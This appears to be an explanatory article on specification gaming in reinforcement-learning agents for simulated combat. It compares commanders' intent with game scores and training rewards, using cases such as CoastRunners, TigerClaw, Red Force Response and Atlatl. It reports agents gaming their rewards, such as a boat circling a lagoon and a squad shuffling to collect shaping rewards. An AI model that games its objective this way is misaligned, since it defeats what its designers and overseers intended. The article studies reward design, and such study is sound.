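# Specification gaming in simulated combat: when an agent's score and the commander's intent part ways

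## Orders, scores and rewards in simulated combat

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its designer intended. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had by then collected around 60 examples from AI research. In simulated combat the objective is usually a number, such as damage inflicted, losses taken or ground held, and the player pursuing it may be an agent, a computer program that chooses its own moves. Commanders want outcomes, such as a crossing open by morning or an enemy brigade kept out of a city, with their own force still fit to fight the next day. The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome, and an agent can often improve it by means no commander would accept.

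### Wargames and simulations

Modern wargaming dates from 1820s Prussia, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres. Wargaming still has no single agreed definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. A simulation, which is narrower, runs one or more models of a system or process forward through time. The kind relevant here is a "constructive" simulation, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment. A wargame may use one to work out who hit whom, but it also includes the players, the umpire, the scenario and the analysis afterwards.

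Strictly speaking, two programs fighting each other are not playing a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires people to make the decisions in a wargame, and classes a game played by an automated system as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. Many people ignore this rule, but the distinction matters because human players can do without a score. An umpire tells them what their decisions led to, and they argue about it afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence considers a wargame unlikely to be the right tool when the required output is numerical. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a numerical score, so when it replaces a human player, somebody has to write one that the game may never have needed before.

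Armed forces use wargames to train people, test plans and inform decisions. Games with human players are slow to design and awkward to replay, so there is interest in artificial players. According to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned its GenWar lab, due to open in 2026, around language models that would act as staff advisers or enemy leaders, or even play both sides. Players could go back a turn and try another move. Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, said the models' rough answers speed up human learning, but did not claim that they decide optimally. AI can also help with a wargame without playing in it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), WarMatrix speeds up the analysis and leaves planning and adjudication to human judgement.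 The Air Force first used it in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026.

A more ambitious use is to search for plans. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that copies a small-unit leader's digital map, with friendly and enemy positions, into a combat simulator. An agent then tries out courses of action (candidate plans) in the simulator, and the system is meant to return the best one to the leader. Squads and platoons plan in hours, so Corbett allowed six hours for the whole process on one desktop computer.

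### Learning from reward

Most computer players in combat simulations are still scripted agents, which follow hand-written rules. They are predictable, and as Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, observed, they cope badly with situations that the rules did not anticipate. Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, which in Corbett's system consists of the coordinates of the squad and of its objective. It takes an action, such as a movement or a shot. The simulator then returns a new state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state (strictly, a probability for each possible action), and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

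G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this setup, the designer can convey what the squad should achieve only through these rewards.

Corbett's rewards for one mission, an "attack to destroy", in which a unit must render an enemy force ineffective, were these:

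| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (episode ends) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (episode ends) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps used up (episode ends) | 0 |

An untrained agent moves at random and could wander through a village for a very long time before it destroyed anyone, so the designer adds small intermediate rewards that it can learn from before it ever wins, a practice called reward shaping. Discounting makes these rewards matter more than their size suggests. With γ at 0.99, the value Corbett used, the +5 for victory is worth about 0.03 to an agent 500 decisions away from it, while a reward of 0.002 at every decision is worth about 0.2 in total.

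### What a commander asks for

Soldiers instead receive their objective as commander's intent, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), following joint doctrine, defines as a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates should be able to act on it without further orders, even after the plan has failed. It should be easy for soldiers two echelons down to remember, and it is probably too long if it exceeds a brief paragraph.

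A statement of commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation and how it relates to what the higher commander is trying to do. Key tasks are the significant things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling terrain or having some effect on the enemy, and the commander gives a purpose for each. The end state is a set of conditions covering the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and civil considerations. Intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative.

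A simulator can check parts of a commander's intent, such as who holds a hill. But the end state combines different kinds of conditions without a rule for weighing them against each other. A commander who wants the hill, an intact battalion and a standing village has not said how many soldiers or houses the hill is worth. A single score has to set those values, even for trades the commander would refuse outright. The purpose also lets a subordinate recognise when a task is no longer worth doing or when another task would serve better, which a total of points cannot do.

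The U.S. Army gives the example of Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy forces, cut communications and set up roadblocks, and German reports put their strength at as much as ten times the real figure. A score for reaching assigned positions would have been very low, even though the paratroopers achieved much of the drop's purpose. A longer formula might have given them credit for this in that one operation, but its author would have had to anticipate the wind. Commanders state their intent to guide troops in situations that nobody anticipated.

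### The two gaps

Simulated combat has objectives at three levels. The commander's intent is the purpose of the operation, its end state and the limits on how to reach it. The game score is the number the simulation computes to rate a running or finished game. The training reward is the number a learning agent receives step by step. Designers sometimes use the score directly as the reward, but often they create a different one. For example, Black and Darken evaluated their agents by the game score of Atlatl, a simple combat simulation, but trained them on a separate reward with an added penalty and bonus.

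The intent–score gap is the difference between what the commander wants and what the simulation rewards. Suppose a commander wants a town held so that a relief column can pass through, but the simulation awards points for destroying enemy strength. An agent that abandons the town to chase retreating units earns more points than one that stays, but the relief column can't get through.

The score–reward gap is the difference between the simulation's game score and the reward the agent learns to collect. Suppose the designer of the same simulation adds a small training reward for every move towards the enemy, to get the agent started. An agent that shuffles back and forth in front of the enemy position can keep collecting that reward while its game score stays at zero.

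Checking one gap does not tell a designer about the other. In the abandoned town, training may have worked perfectly, and a rising score would confirm only that. A designer who has debated the score with experienced officers until it reflects the intent well still does not know whether the agent is learning to raise it. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning for operational-level command, lists the complexity of defining the training precisely among the difficulties that increase as applications broaden. It advises the US Department of Defense to consider narrower problems first.

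### Gaming, loopholes and bad training

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game's score was also the training reward, so the failure came entirely from the difference between that score and the intended aim of winning the race.

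The case is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of targets hit may be a fair measure of racing among people who are trying to race. Designers can seldom do without proxies. In the dungeon game NetHack, players so rarely achieve the real goal that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing, so designers commonly train on the game's score; in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Better learning does not help either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm that cannot find it ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

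A simulator loophole is a bug, omission or unrealistic rule in the simulated world that lets an agent succeed in a way that would be impossible or forbidden in the real situation. This differs from the problem in CoastRunners, where the score measured the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In the combat simulator behind Corbett's prototype, soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them. An agent could therefore learn an assault on a village that works only because the defenders have to stay outdoors, and changing the score would not fix that. The two kinds of problem are not always easy to separate. StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regenerate so they could shoot them down again were exploiting a rule that worked as designed, and Dharna and colleagues doubt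 that the CoastRunners agent would have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon.

An agent can also miss the intent because it has learned badly, which may look the same from the outside as specification gaming. Bad learning is the explanation if the intended behaviour would have earned a higher score. In CoastRunners it would not have, because no boat completing the course normally could match the score available in the lagoon.

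Corbett's results are harder to interpret. After nearly four hours of training, the baseline agent had settled at an average reward of 7.75 per episode, with no enemy killed and no friendly soldier lost. A variant without the shaping rewards for kills and losses averaged only 2.04, but with one kill per episode. The variant's total leaves out those rewards, but adding them back would still put it below the baseline. With no kills, the baseline squad must have earned its 7.75 by moving towards the enemy, the only other rewarded event in the table. A step forward followed by a step back yields a net 0.0012, so the squad can gain reward just by moving back and forth.

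Corbett's explanation is that the agent reached a local optimum, settling early on a passable policy and never finding the better one. The published values partly support this, since destroying a squad of ten without loss would score 9.5, more than any of the five training runs earned. But if victories were as common as defeats, and kills as common as losses, the large entries for victory and defeat would cancel out. Each death would subtract slightly more than each kill added, so fighting would score slightly below zero on average. If these soldiers could do no better against an enemy of equal size, staying out of the fight scored higher, and the agent was gaming its reward. Using the same table to score a competent attack planned by a person would largely settle which explanation is right.

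## Choosing what to measure: damage, losses, ground and time

Military assessors use measures of performance to record how well a force carried out a task, such as how many of its bombs hit a bridge. They use measures of effectiveness to record progress towards the end state, such as how much enemy supply still gets across the river. Every bomb could hit the bridge and supplies could still cross by ferry. Performance is usually easier to count, so designers may be tempted to score a simulated battle on it.

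### Guns on merchant ships

In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951), both former operations analysts for the US Navy, describe a wartime argument that depended on this distinction. Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and some ships received anti-aircraft guns and crews. Many other places needed the guns too. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 percent of attacks. The guns made the sailors feel safer but hardly seemed worth installing, and the argument went on for nearly a year.

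But the guns were there to keep the ships afloat. Analysts therefore compared ships that had fired on their attackers with ships that had no gun or had not used it. Gunfire made the bombing much less accurate, and ships that fired were more likely to escape, in both low-level and dive-bombing attacks. Morse and Kimball reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half, and the analysis settled the argument in favour of the guns. Under the original measure, the other 96 percent of attacks had counted as failures, even when the gunfire had made the bombs miss.

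Surprise may account for part of the difference, because a crew caught by surprise may never fire and a surprised ship is probably easier to hit. Even so, the analysts were estimating the right quantity. An agent controlling such a gun and rewarded for each aircraft shot down might learn to hold its fire until the aircraft was close enough to hit, possibly after the bombs had fallen.

Even a count of ships lost can mislead if analysts divide it by the wrong quantity. In the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942, groups of U-boats sank about as many ships per attack on large convoys as on small ones. Each ship in a large convoy therefore ran a smaller risk, but losses per attack did not show this. Morse and Kimball took the share of ships lost on the crossing as the correct measure, and on this evidence the authorities made convoys larger.

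Sometimes the options do such different things that analysts have to convert their effects to a common unit. In late 1942 the British could send aircraft to escort convoys, to hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay or to bomb the U-boats' bases. The bombing sank no submarines in port, so a count of submarines sunk would have made it look useless. However, about 1,100 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) reduced the Germans' time at sea by around 15 U-boat-months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one per hundred sorties. Patrols in the Bay saved four or five ships per hundred sorties. Escorts saved about three if they accompanied every convoy, but about 30 if they flew only to convoys under threat.

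These figures rest on several rough estimates, and Morse and Kimball advised treating such different options as equal unless their results differed by a factor of about three. This rule is sensible when a person is choosing among a few plans, but a learning agent will switch to any course of action it finds that scores slightly higher, even if its advantage comes entirely from an error in the estimates.

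### The body count in Vietnam

The best-known military measure to go wrong is the count of enemy dead in the Vietnam War. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) explains that American commanders in Normandy in 1944 could follow their progress on a map. They also counted the troops ashore and the Germans killed or captured, but ground was the most visible measure of progress, and taking it led towards victory. South Vietnam had no clear front lines, and occupying ground no longer showed that an army was winning, so commanders needed a substitute.

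Enemy dead were an obvious thing to count in Vietnam because killing the enemy was one of the American command's stated goals. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, the US government gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, several objectives for the year. These included wearing down communist forces as fast as they could field new men and increasing the share of the population living in secure areas. Westmoreland treated attrition as the necessary first step.

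Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, followed this logic. Daddis reports that in one phase the Americans inflicted 170 casualties, while one of their own men was killed and 23 were wounded. Major General William DePuy, who had taken control of the fighting, was extremely satisfied with the results. Yet much of the Viet Cong's power came from its political organisation in the villages, which the Americans overlooked while they searched for enemy formations. Daddis describes the American gains as short-lived.

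The count was also unreliable because field units supplied the figures by which their superiors judged them. A patrol could raise its count by killing more enemy soldiers, but also by guessing, counting a body twice or reporting a dead villager as a soldier. According to the magazine Guernica, pressure for high counts ran from the Pentagon through Westmoreland's headquarters down to the patrols. Scripps News' *Body Counts Didn't Mean Success in Vietnam, Won't With ISIS* reported that the United States claimed more than 950,000 enemy dead by the end of the war, and that Pentagon officials later admitted this figure was too high by as much as a third. The total may still have been close to the truth, because many communist soldiers died where nobody could count them.

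Historians disagree about how much the body count mattered in the Vietnam War. Guernica quotes Alain Enthoven, an assistant secretary of defense, who called it "the measure of success". Daddis says it is inaccurate and too simple to claim that the Army just counted bodies. An official directive reproduced in DocsTeach's *MACV Directive 88* lists 110 measures for assessing the campaign against the insurgents. War on the Rocks, which takes most of its details from Daddis, counts more than 180 measures and adds that Westmoreland knew the limits of the body count. It says the worst inaccuracies and incentives arose in field units, which relied too heavily on the count. According to Small Wars Journal, the emphasis moved to security in villages and hamlets after the Tet Offensive of 1968.

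Having more measures did not solve the problem. A HistoryNet review of Daddis's book mentions 14,000 pounds of reports a day, far more than anyone could analyse. It says he concluded that the measures hid serious deficiencies and so contributed to the American failure. The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different people. Headquarters staff can read a hundred measures and distrust them all, but a company commander whose superiors ask about one number has good reason to raise it, and a learning agent is in the same position as the commander.

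A simulator removes one of the two faults, since it records exactly which units have died and an agent can't exaggerate the count. The other fault remains, because Westmoreland could not have learned who controlled the villages even from an accurate count of enemy dead.

### The usual candidates

Designers of combat simulations tend to choose from a short list of measures. Most of these change often during a game, take almost no computation and are easy to trace to a particular action. These qualities help an agent learn, but they have nothing to do with what the commander wants.

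| Measure | What it stands for | Why designers like it | How it can improve while the mission fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inflicted | The enemy's loss of fighting power | It changes often, and the simulator records who fired | Artillery with orders to silence a missile battery shells easy truck convoys instead |
| Own losses | Survival of the force | It changes often and is easy to trace to a decision | A battalion with orders to relieve a besieged garrison stays in camp and loses nobody |
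| Exchange ratio (enemy losses divided by own) | Efficiency, and which side will run out first | It allows comparison between battles of different sizes | Escorts leave a convoy to hunt stragglers, and other raiders sink the cargo ships |
| Cells or cities held | Control of ground and people | The simulator can read it off the map at any moment | Units spread across empty desert, one to a cell, and lose the only airfield |
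| Distance advanced | Progress towards an objective | It changes with almost every move, long before any fighting | Tanks outrun their fuel trucks and stop short of the objective |
| Time taken | Acting before the enemy can respond | The clock is free and unambiguous | A column reaches a river early because it left its bridging engineers behind |
| Final victory | The end state, as far as a rule can express it | It is harder to earn by side activities | A force captures a port, as the rule requires, but wrecks the docks the commander needed |

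A measure can also get worse while the mission is succeeding. Morse and Kimball describe aircraft that used magnetic detectors to find submerged U-boats in the Strait of Gibraltar. Two contacts in the first two months led to sinkings, and a third contact soon followed. After that, no U-boat attempted the passage into the Mediterranean for more than six months. A count of U-boats sunk would have been zero during those months, when the barrier was working best. An agent scored on that count would have had a reason to leave gaps in the barrier so that more U-boats came through.

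The exchange ratio is more informative than either side's losses alone. In the convoy battles, the number of merchant ships sunk per attack, k, was roughly proportional to the number of U-boats, n, and inversely proportional to the number of escorts, c. The number of U-boats sunk, l, was roughly proportional to both n and c. Dividing one by the other gives

l / k ∝ (n × c) / (n / c) = c²

so doubling the escorts roughly quadrupled the number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost, at least for middling numbers of escorts. The size of the U-boat group cancels out.

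The ratio of kills to losses is awkward as a score because a force that kills one scout and loses nobody has an infinite ratio, which further fighting can only lower. Subtracting losses from kills avoids this problem, but it gives a battle with 20 kills and 19 losses the same score as one with a single kill and no losses, which a commander who needs the force again tomorrow would not regard as equal.

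Final victory is the measure closest to the commander's intent, but it is hard to tell which of the thousands of earlier decisions led to it, so designers often combine it with reward shaping.

### TigerClaw and the National Training Center map

The US Army Research Laboratory had to make these choices when it adapted the commercial strategy game StarCraft II for research on command. The game's own scoring values a player's units and buildings by the resources they represent, which has little to do with a ground attack. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, replaced it for a scenario called TigerClaw. In TigerClaw, a Blue armoured force must cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, and defeat the Red force defending the other side. The new points served as both game score and training reward:

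- +10 when a Blue unit crosses the wadi, and −10 when it retreats back across
- +10 when a Red unit is destroyed, and −10 when a Blue unit is destroyed

The designers gave Blue points for crossing so that it would attack and take the ground Red held, and they scored kills and losses so that it would destroy Red without wasting its own units. Goecks and colleagues wanted behaviour that a military expert would find reasonable, and they noted that designers could add further terms based on the commander's intent.

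*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes Blue as only a supporting force, which crosses and defeats the defenders so that the main force can pass through its positions and continue the attack. The reward has no term for whether the main force could do so. This hardly matters in a complete victory, because Blue is across and Red is gone. But Blue could also collect points for crossing and for many kills while leaving one Red anti-tank unit covering the crossing point.

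The agents' results look good or bad depending on the measure. In the tests by Goecks and colleagues, a trained agent earned slightly more reward than a human player and lost fewer units, although the human played only ten battles. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, later trained four agents on the same reward. Two learned in the ordinary way. The other two followed a curriculum, starting near the end of a recorded human game and working back towards the beginning. One agent of each kind also received an image of the battlefield that included the terrain. The average losses were as follows, with the exchange ratio worked out from them:

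| Player | Red units lost | Blue units lost | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.00 | 2.80 | 6.1 |
| Curriculum, with image | 13.17 | 2.94 | 4.5 |
| Curriculum, without image | 13.08 | 10.66 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary training, with image | 15.02 | 13.57 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary training, without image | 12.33 | 11.22 | 1.1 |

The ordinary agent with the image inflicted the most damage of the four agents but also suffered the heaviest losses. It was not gaming the reward, because the curriculum agent with the image earned about 102 points from kills and losses combined, compared with its 15. But a designer who scored only damage would have picked the ordinary agent, even though it lost nearly as many units as it destroyed.

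The laboratory's second map represented the area around Fort Irwin, California, home of the Army's National Training Center (NTC). Red attacked, and Blue started in defence of the fort. According to Dabholkar and colleagues, the designers kept the points for kills and losses but dropped those for terrain, to encourage Blue to defend and concentrate on maximising Red's losses. One aim was to find out whether Blue would adopt a defensive strategy, but the trained agent pursued the Red units aggressively and destroyed them.

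The reward allowed Blue to leave the fort. Removing the bonus for advancing took away one reason to leave but gave Blue no reason to stay. Blue earned ten points for destroying a Red unit anywhere and lost no points for leaving the fort undefended. It is less clear whether the agent failed the mission, because defenders may legitimately counterattack and maximising Red's losses was part of what the designers wanted. Dabholkar and colleagues were mainly studying how agents behave when an enemy tampers with their information, and they do not report whether Blue's pursuit left the fort exposed. A score for keeping Red out of the fort would have shown this, while leaving Blue free to wait or attack.

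### Red Force Response

Red Force Response, a British project, put more weight on the outcome. The tool trains agents to play the enemy so that a Blue commander can see which enemy plans would do the most damage. The consultancy Frazer-Nash developed it under a programme of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Chance, Pender and colleagues presented it at a NATO meeting in their paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*.

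In one scenario, Red aircraft had to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. Each Red unit earned +1 for destroying a Blue unit, and all surviving Red units earned +1 when the last Blue armoured unit was destroyed. A small penalty at every time step encouraged them to act. Chance and colleagues wanted to "reward outcome rather than method" so that the agent could find plans nobody had suggested.

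The trained agent won 91 percent of its games, compared with 27 percent for a plan written by a user. Its aircraft waited at the edge of the Blue air defences until they could attack them together. Its fighters also learned to protect a satellite ground station that kept the rest of the force informed about Blue's positions. The reward had no term for protecting the station, but the agent found that doing so helped it win, as a good subordinate might have done.

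Even so, the rewarded outcome was narrower than Red's mission, which was to keep Blue off the bridges. Red could have done that by delaying the armour or forcing it to turn back, but only destruction earned points. The published rewards also include no direct penalty for losing an aircraft. A lost aircraft only misses later rewards, including its share of the victory bonus. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real Red commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable, but argue that Blue should prepare for high-risk plans anyway. This is reasonable for a tool that looks for dangers, but treating the plans as predictions would be a mistake, because the reward contains only the designers' guess at what the enemy wants, and a real enemy may value its aircraft much more highly.

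In the other scenario, Red defended a stretch of coast. It earned 5 points for attacking an enemy unit, 0.5 for moving one of its own, and a victory bonus of 100 plus one point for every unused time step out of 10,800. The victory bonus was therefore 9,900 points for a win after 1,000 steps but only 1,900 for a win after 9,000. The designers wanted efficient victories, but a slow victory may be just as good for a defender, and a commander might prefer it if it saves missiles for the next attack.

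### What the scores leave out

Morse and Kimball held that an analyst supplies the quantitative part of a decision and the responsible officer then adds considerations such as morale and politics. They accepted that some important things have no usable number, and they told analysts to point out these omissions so that the officer could allow for them. Nobody makes that allowance for an agent during training. If the reward has no term for something, the agent will protect it only when doing so happens to help with something the reward does measure.

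Civilians are the clearest example of what these rewards leave out. According to Waytowich and colleagues, the Red force in TigerClaw occupies a neutral city, but the reward has no term for the city or the people in it. The rewards for the NTC map and for Red Force Response have no term for civilians either. Adding a penalty for harming civilians would have no effect unless the simulation also contained civilians.

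Scores also tend to omit rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and against whom soldiers may use force, whatever the result. The simulator behind Red Force Response's bridge scenario could represent part of such a rule, because its sensors first detect an object, then recognise its type, and only at the highest level identify which side it belongs to. A commander might forbid firing before a target's side is identified, but the reward has no penalty for it.

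Rewards often leave out supply even when the simulator tracks it. Goecks and colleagues also ran TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator that can rank plans by fuel and ammunition use as well as by casualties. Their agent received information about fuel and ammunition, but its reward covered only damage, destruction and distance from the goal. Compared with a commander that followed expert-written rules, the agent cut average Blue casualties from about 4 to 0.4 and raised Red casualties from 5.4 to 8.4. These are large improvements, but in quantities the agent was trained to improve. In the StarCraft version, the best curriculum agent moved its tanks almost four times as far as the human player did. Waytowich and colleagues note that this could have used more fuel, which the agent's reward did not penalize.

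Fitness for the next battle can be measured by how long damage keeps a ship out of service. Morse and Kimball describe a British study of damage to cruisers that counted the months each ship lost, with a sunk cruiser counting as 36 months, about the time needed to build a new one. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties, so planners using a simple count would have focused on bombs falling from above. But the average torpedo casualty accounted for about three times as many months as the average bomb casualty, and much of the bomb damage came from near misses that exploded underwater. Morse and Kimball concluded that new cruisers needed better protection below the waterline, even if that meant less armour above it.

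TigerClaw's reward subtracts ten points for a destroyed unit and nothing for a badly damaged one. The best curriculum agent lost only about three units per battle, but its tanks finished with an average of 36 percent of their health and its aircraft with 29 percent. The human player's tanks finished with 29 percent and the aircraft with 60 percent. Blue's mission was to prepare the way for a larger attack, so the condition of those units mattered. The simulator already recorded unit health, and the designers could have included it in the score.

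## Combining the measures into one score and checking it on paper

A designer who adds unit health to a score has to decide how many points to deduct for a damaged tank compared with a lost one or an abandoned bridge. Designers usually use a weighted sum, in which they multiply each measure by a number, its weight, and add the results. The weights set how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another, even if the commander may never have compared the two. Anyone can work out these trade-offs on paper before an agent plays a game.

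### The Atlatl score

Atlatl, the simple combat simulation mentioned earlier, is good to practise on because its whole score fits in a few lines. Christian Darken wrote it at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Blue and Red units fight on a grid of hexagons, some of which are cities, and combat involves no dice. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, gives the score from Blue's side:

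score = (Blue's city points + Blue's combat points) − (Red's city points + Red's combat points)

In each phase of a game, one side takes its turn to use all its units. In every phase, a side earns 24/n points for each city it controls, where n is the number of cities on the map. It also earns one point for each point of strength it takes from an enemy unit. Units start with a strength of 100. When a unit falls below 50, Atlatl removes it from the game and awards the enemy points equal to its remaining strength, so the enemy earns 100 points in all for destroying a unit. Nobody controls a city until a unit enters it. After that, the side that entered last controls it, even if the unit has moved on.

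Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, describe holding cities as a stand-in for all operations to seize and hold something, so a city hexagon may represent an airfield or a hilltop. They say users can easily change the metrics.

### Exchange rates

The score divides 24 points a phase equally among the cities on the map, however many there are. With one city, destroying a unit, which scores 100 points, is worth about 4.2 phases of holding the city. With two cities, each is worth only 12 points a phase, so destroying a unit is worth about 8.3 phases of holding one of them. Adding an unimportant village to a one-city map therefore halves the value of the city the commander cares about.

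The rate also depends on who would otherwise hold the city. If Blue takes it from Red, Blue starts to earn 24 points a phase and Red stops earning them, which moves the score by 48 points a phase. Blue then makes up for a lost unit in just over two phases.

Some points of damage earn more than others. Reducing a fresh unit to a strength of 50 earns 50 points. One more point of damage removes the unit and earns another 50, because the opposing side also collects the 49 points of strength that remain. Reducing two units to exactly half strength therefore earns as much as destroying one, even though both damaged units can still fight.

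The length of the game also affects how much each measure counts. In Black's experiments, a game on a board ten hexagons wide lasted 40 phases, and each side had between five and ten units. Holding the single city throughout would earn 960 points, and destroying the whole enemy force would earn between 500 and 1,000. The two are about equal against ten units, but against five the city is worth nearly twice as much as the enemy force. Doubling the number of phases would double the city's value relative to the enemy force, even with the same weights.

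No commander seems to have chosen these rates, and Black's account of the score gives no military reason for 24 points rather than 10 or 100. Any fixed score will do if researchers only want to compare learning methods, but the choice of rates matters a great deal if somebody uses the same score to recommend a plan.

A commander might also reject a constant rate. In a weighted sum, losing the fourth unit lowers the score by as much as losing the first, but a commander with five units can probably spare one and may be unable to fight on after losing four. The score also gives a Blue unit and a Red unit equal weight, which would not suit a force with plenty of reserves or one with none.

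### Two games with the wrong winner

Suppose Blue has orders to take a city so that a relief column can pass through it when the game ends. The two invented games below each have ten phases and one city. To keep them simple, both sides move in every phase.

In game A, Blue rushes into the city and holds it in phases 3 to 8. Red counterattacks and holds it in phases 9 and 10. Blue inflicts 50 points of damage and loses 100. In game B, Red gets there first and holds the city in phases 4 to 8. Blue wears the defenders down, takes the city in phase 9 and still has it after phase 10. Blue inflicts 150 points of damage and loses 50. The scores are:

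- Game A: (6 − 2) × 24 + 50 − 100 = +46
- Game B: (2 − 5) × 24 + 150 − 50 = +28

Game A wins, but the relief column can't pass through a city full of Red troops. The commander would much prefer game B.

Changing the weight on the city cannot fully fix this, because the score depends on how many phases Blue holds the city, while the commander cares which phases those are. If holding the city is worth c points a phase, game A scores 4c − 50 and game B scores 100 − 3c, so B scores higher whenever c is below about 21.4. At 20 points a phase, B scores 40 and A scores 30. But if Blue had lost only 50 points in game A, A would score 80 at that weight and lead again, with Red still in the city at the end.

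Whether the original score works depends on the mission, even on the same map, so other commanders might be happy with it. For example, a rearguard with orders to keep Red out of the city until an evacuation finishes in phase 8 has succeeded in game A and failed in game B.

For the relief column, the designer could score the final state instead. Suppose the side with a unit in the city at the end receives 240 points, as much as it would have earned in ten phases, and the combat points stay as they are. Game A then scores −240 + 50 − 100 = −290 and game B scores 240 + 150 − 50 = +340, which reverses the ranking.

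Final-state scoring has two drawbacks. First, feedback about the city becomes sparse. In a 40-phase game with ten units a side, a Blue agent could make 200 moves before it found out whether it had earned the 240 points. Second, it encourages last-turn rushes. Atlatl already has some trouble with these because no enemy turn follows the last one, and Black adds a bonus to the training reward to discourage units from moving into enemy range at the end. Under the ordinary score, taking the city from Red in the last phase is worth 48 points, less than the value of half a unit. Under final-state scoring it is worth 480, so Blue comes out ahead even if it loses four units on the way in. A single surviving unit would then count as holding the city, even with Red about to retake it. The designer could require Blue to hold the city for the last three phases, or end the game at a random time, but players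 would still have reason to sacrifice units freely as the end approached.

### Ranking games without seeing the score

A designer can extend the comparison of the two games into a test that needs no trained agent. The designer writes a set of short game histories from the same starting position, asks several commanders to rank them independently, then ranks them by score and compares the rankings. The commanders should not see the scores or the formula, because they might start judging by them. If the commanders disagree about a pair of games, the designer should first check whether they understand the mission the same way, since no score can match two conflicting intents.

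Here are games A and B again, with four more invented games and one way a commander waiting for the relief column might rank them.

| Game | What happens | Atlatl score | Final-state score | Commander's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue holds the city early and loses it | +46 | −290 | 6 |
| B | Blue takes the city late and keeps it | +28 | +340 | 2 |
| C | Red holds the city from phase 4; Blue ignores it, inflicts 300 and loses 100 | +32 | −40 | 3 |
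| D | A Blue unit passes through the city in phase 3 and leaves; nobody fights, and Red ends the game at the city's edge | +192 | 0 | 4 |
| E | Blue takes the city in phase 5 and keeps it, inflicts 150 and loses 50 | +244 | +340 | 1 |
| F | Red holds the city from phase 4; Blue stays away and nobody fights | −168 | −240 | 5 |

This commander puts game C third because Red has lost three units and Blue could probably retake the city. In game D the city is empty, but a full-strength Red force is about to enter it.

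Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes every pair of histories and compares the expert's preference with the order of the scores:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the score and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs tied only by the score, and Y counts pairs tied only by the expert. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

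Six games make 15 pairs. The Atlatl score agrees with the commander on 9 and disagrees on 6, which gives (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2. Final-state scoring agrees on 13, disagrees on 1 (C and D) and ties on 1 (B and E), which gives (13 − 1)/√(15 × 14), or about 0.83. The tie shows a separate weakness, because final-state scoring ignores that Blue has held the city for six phases in game E and only two in game B.

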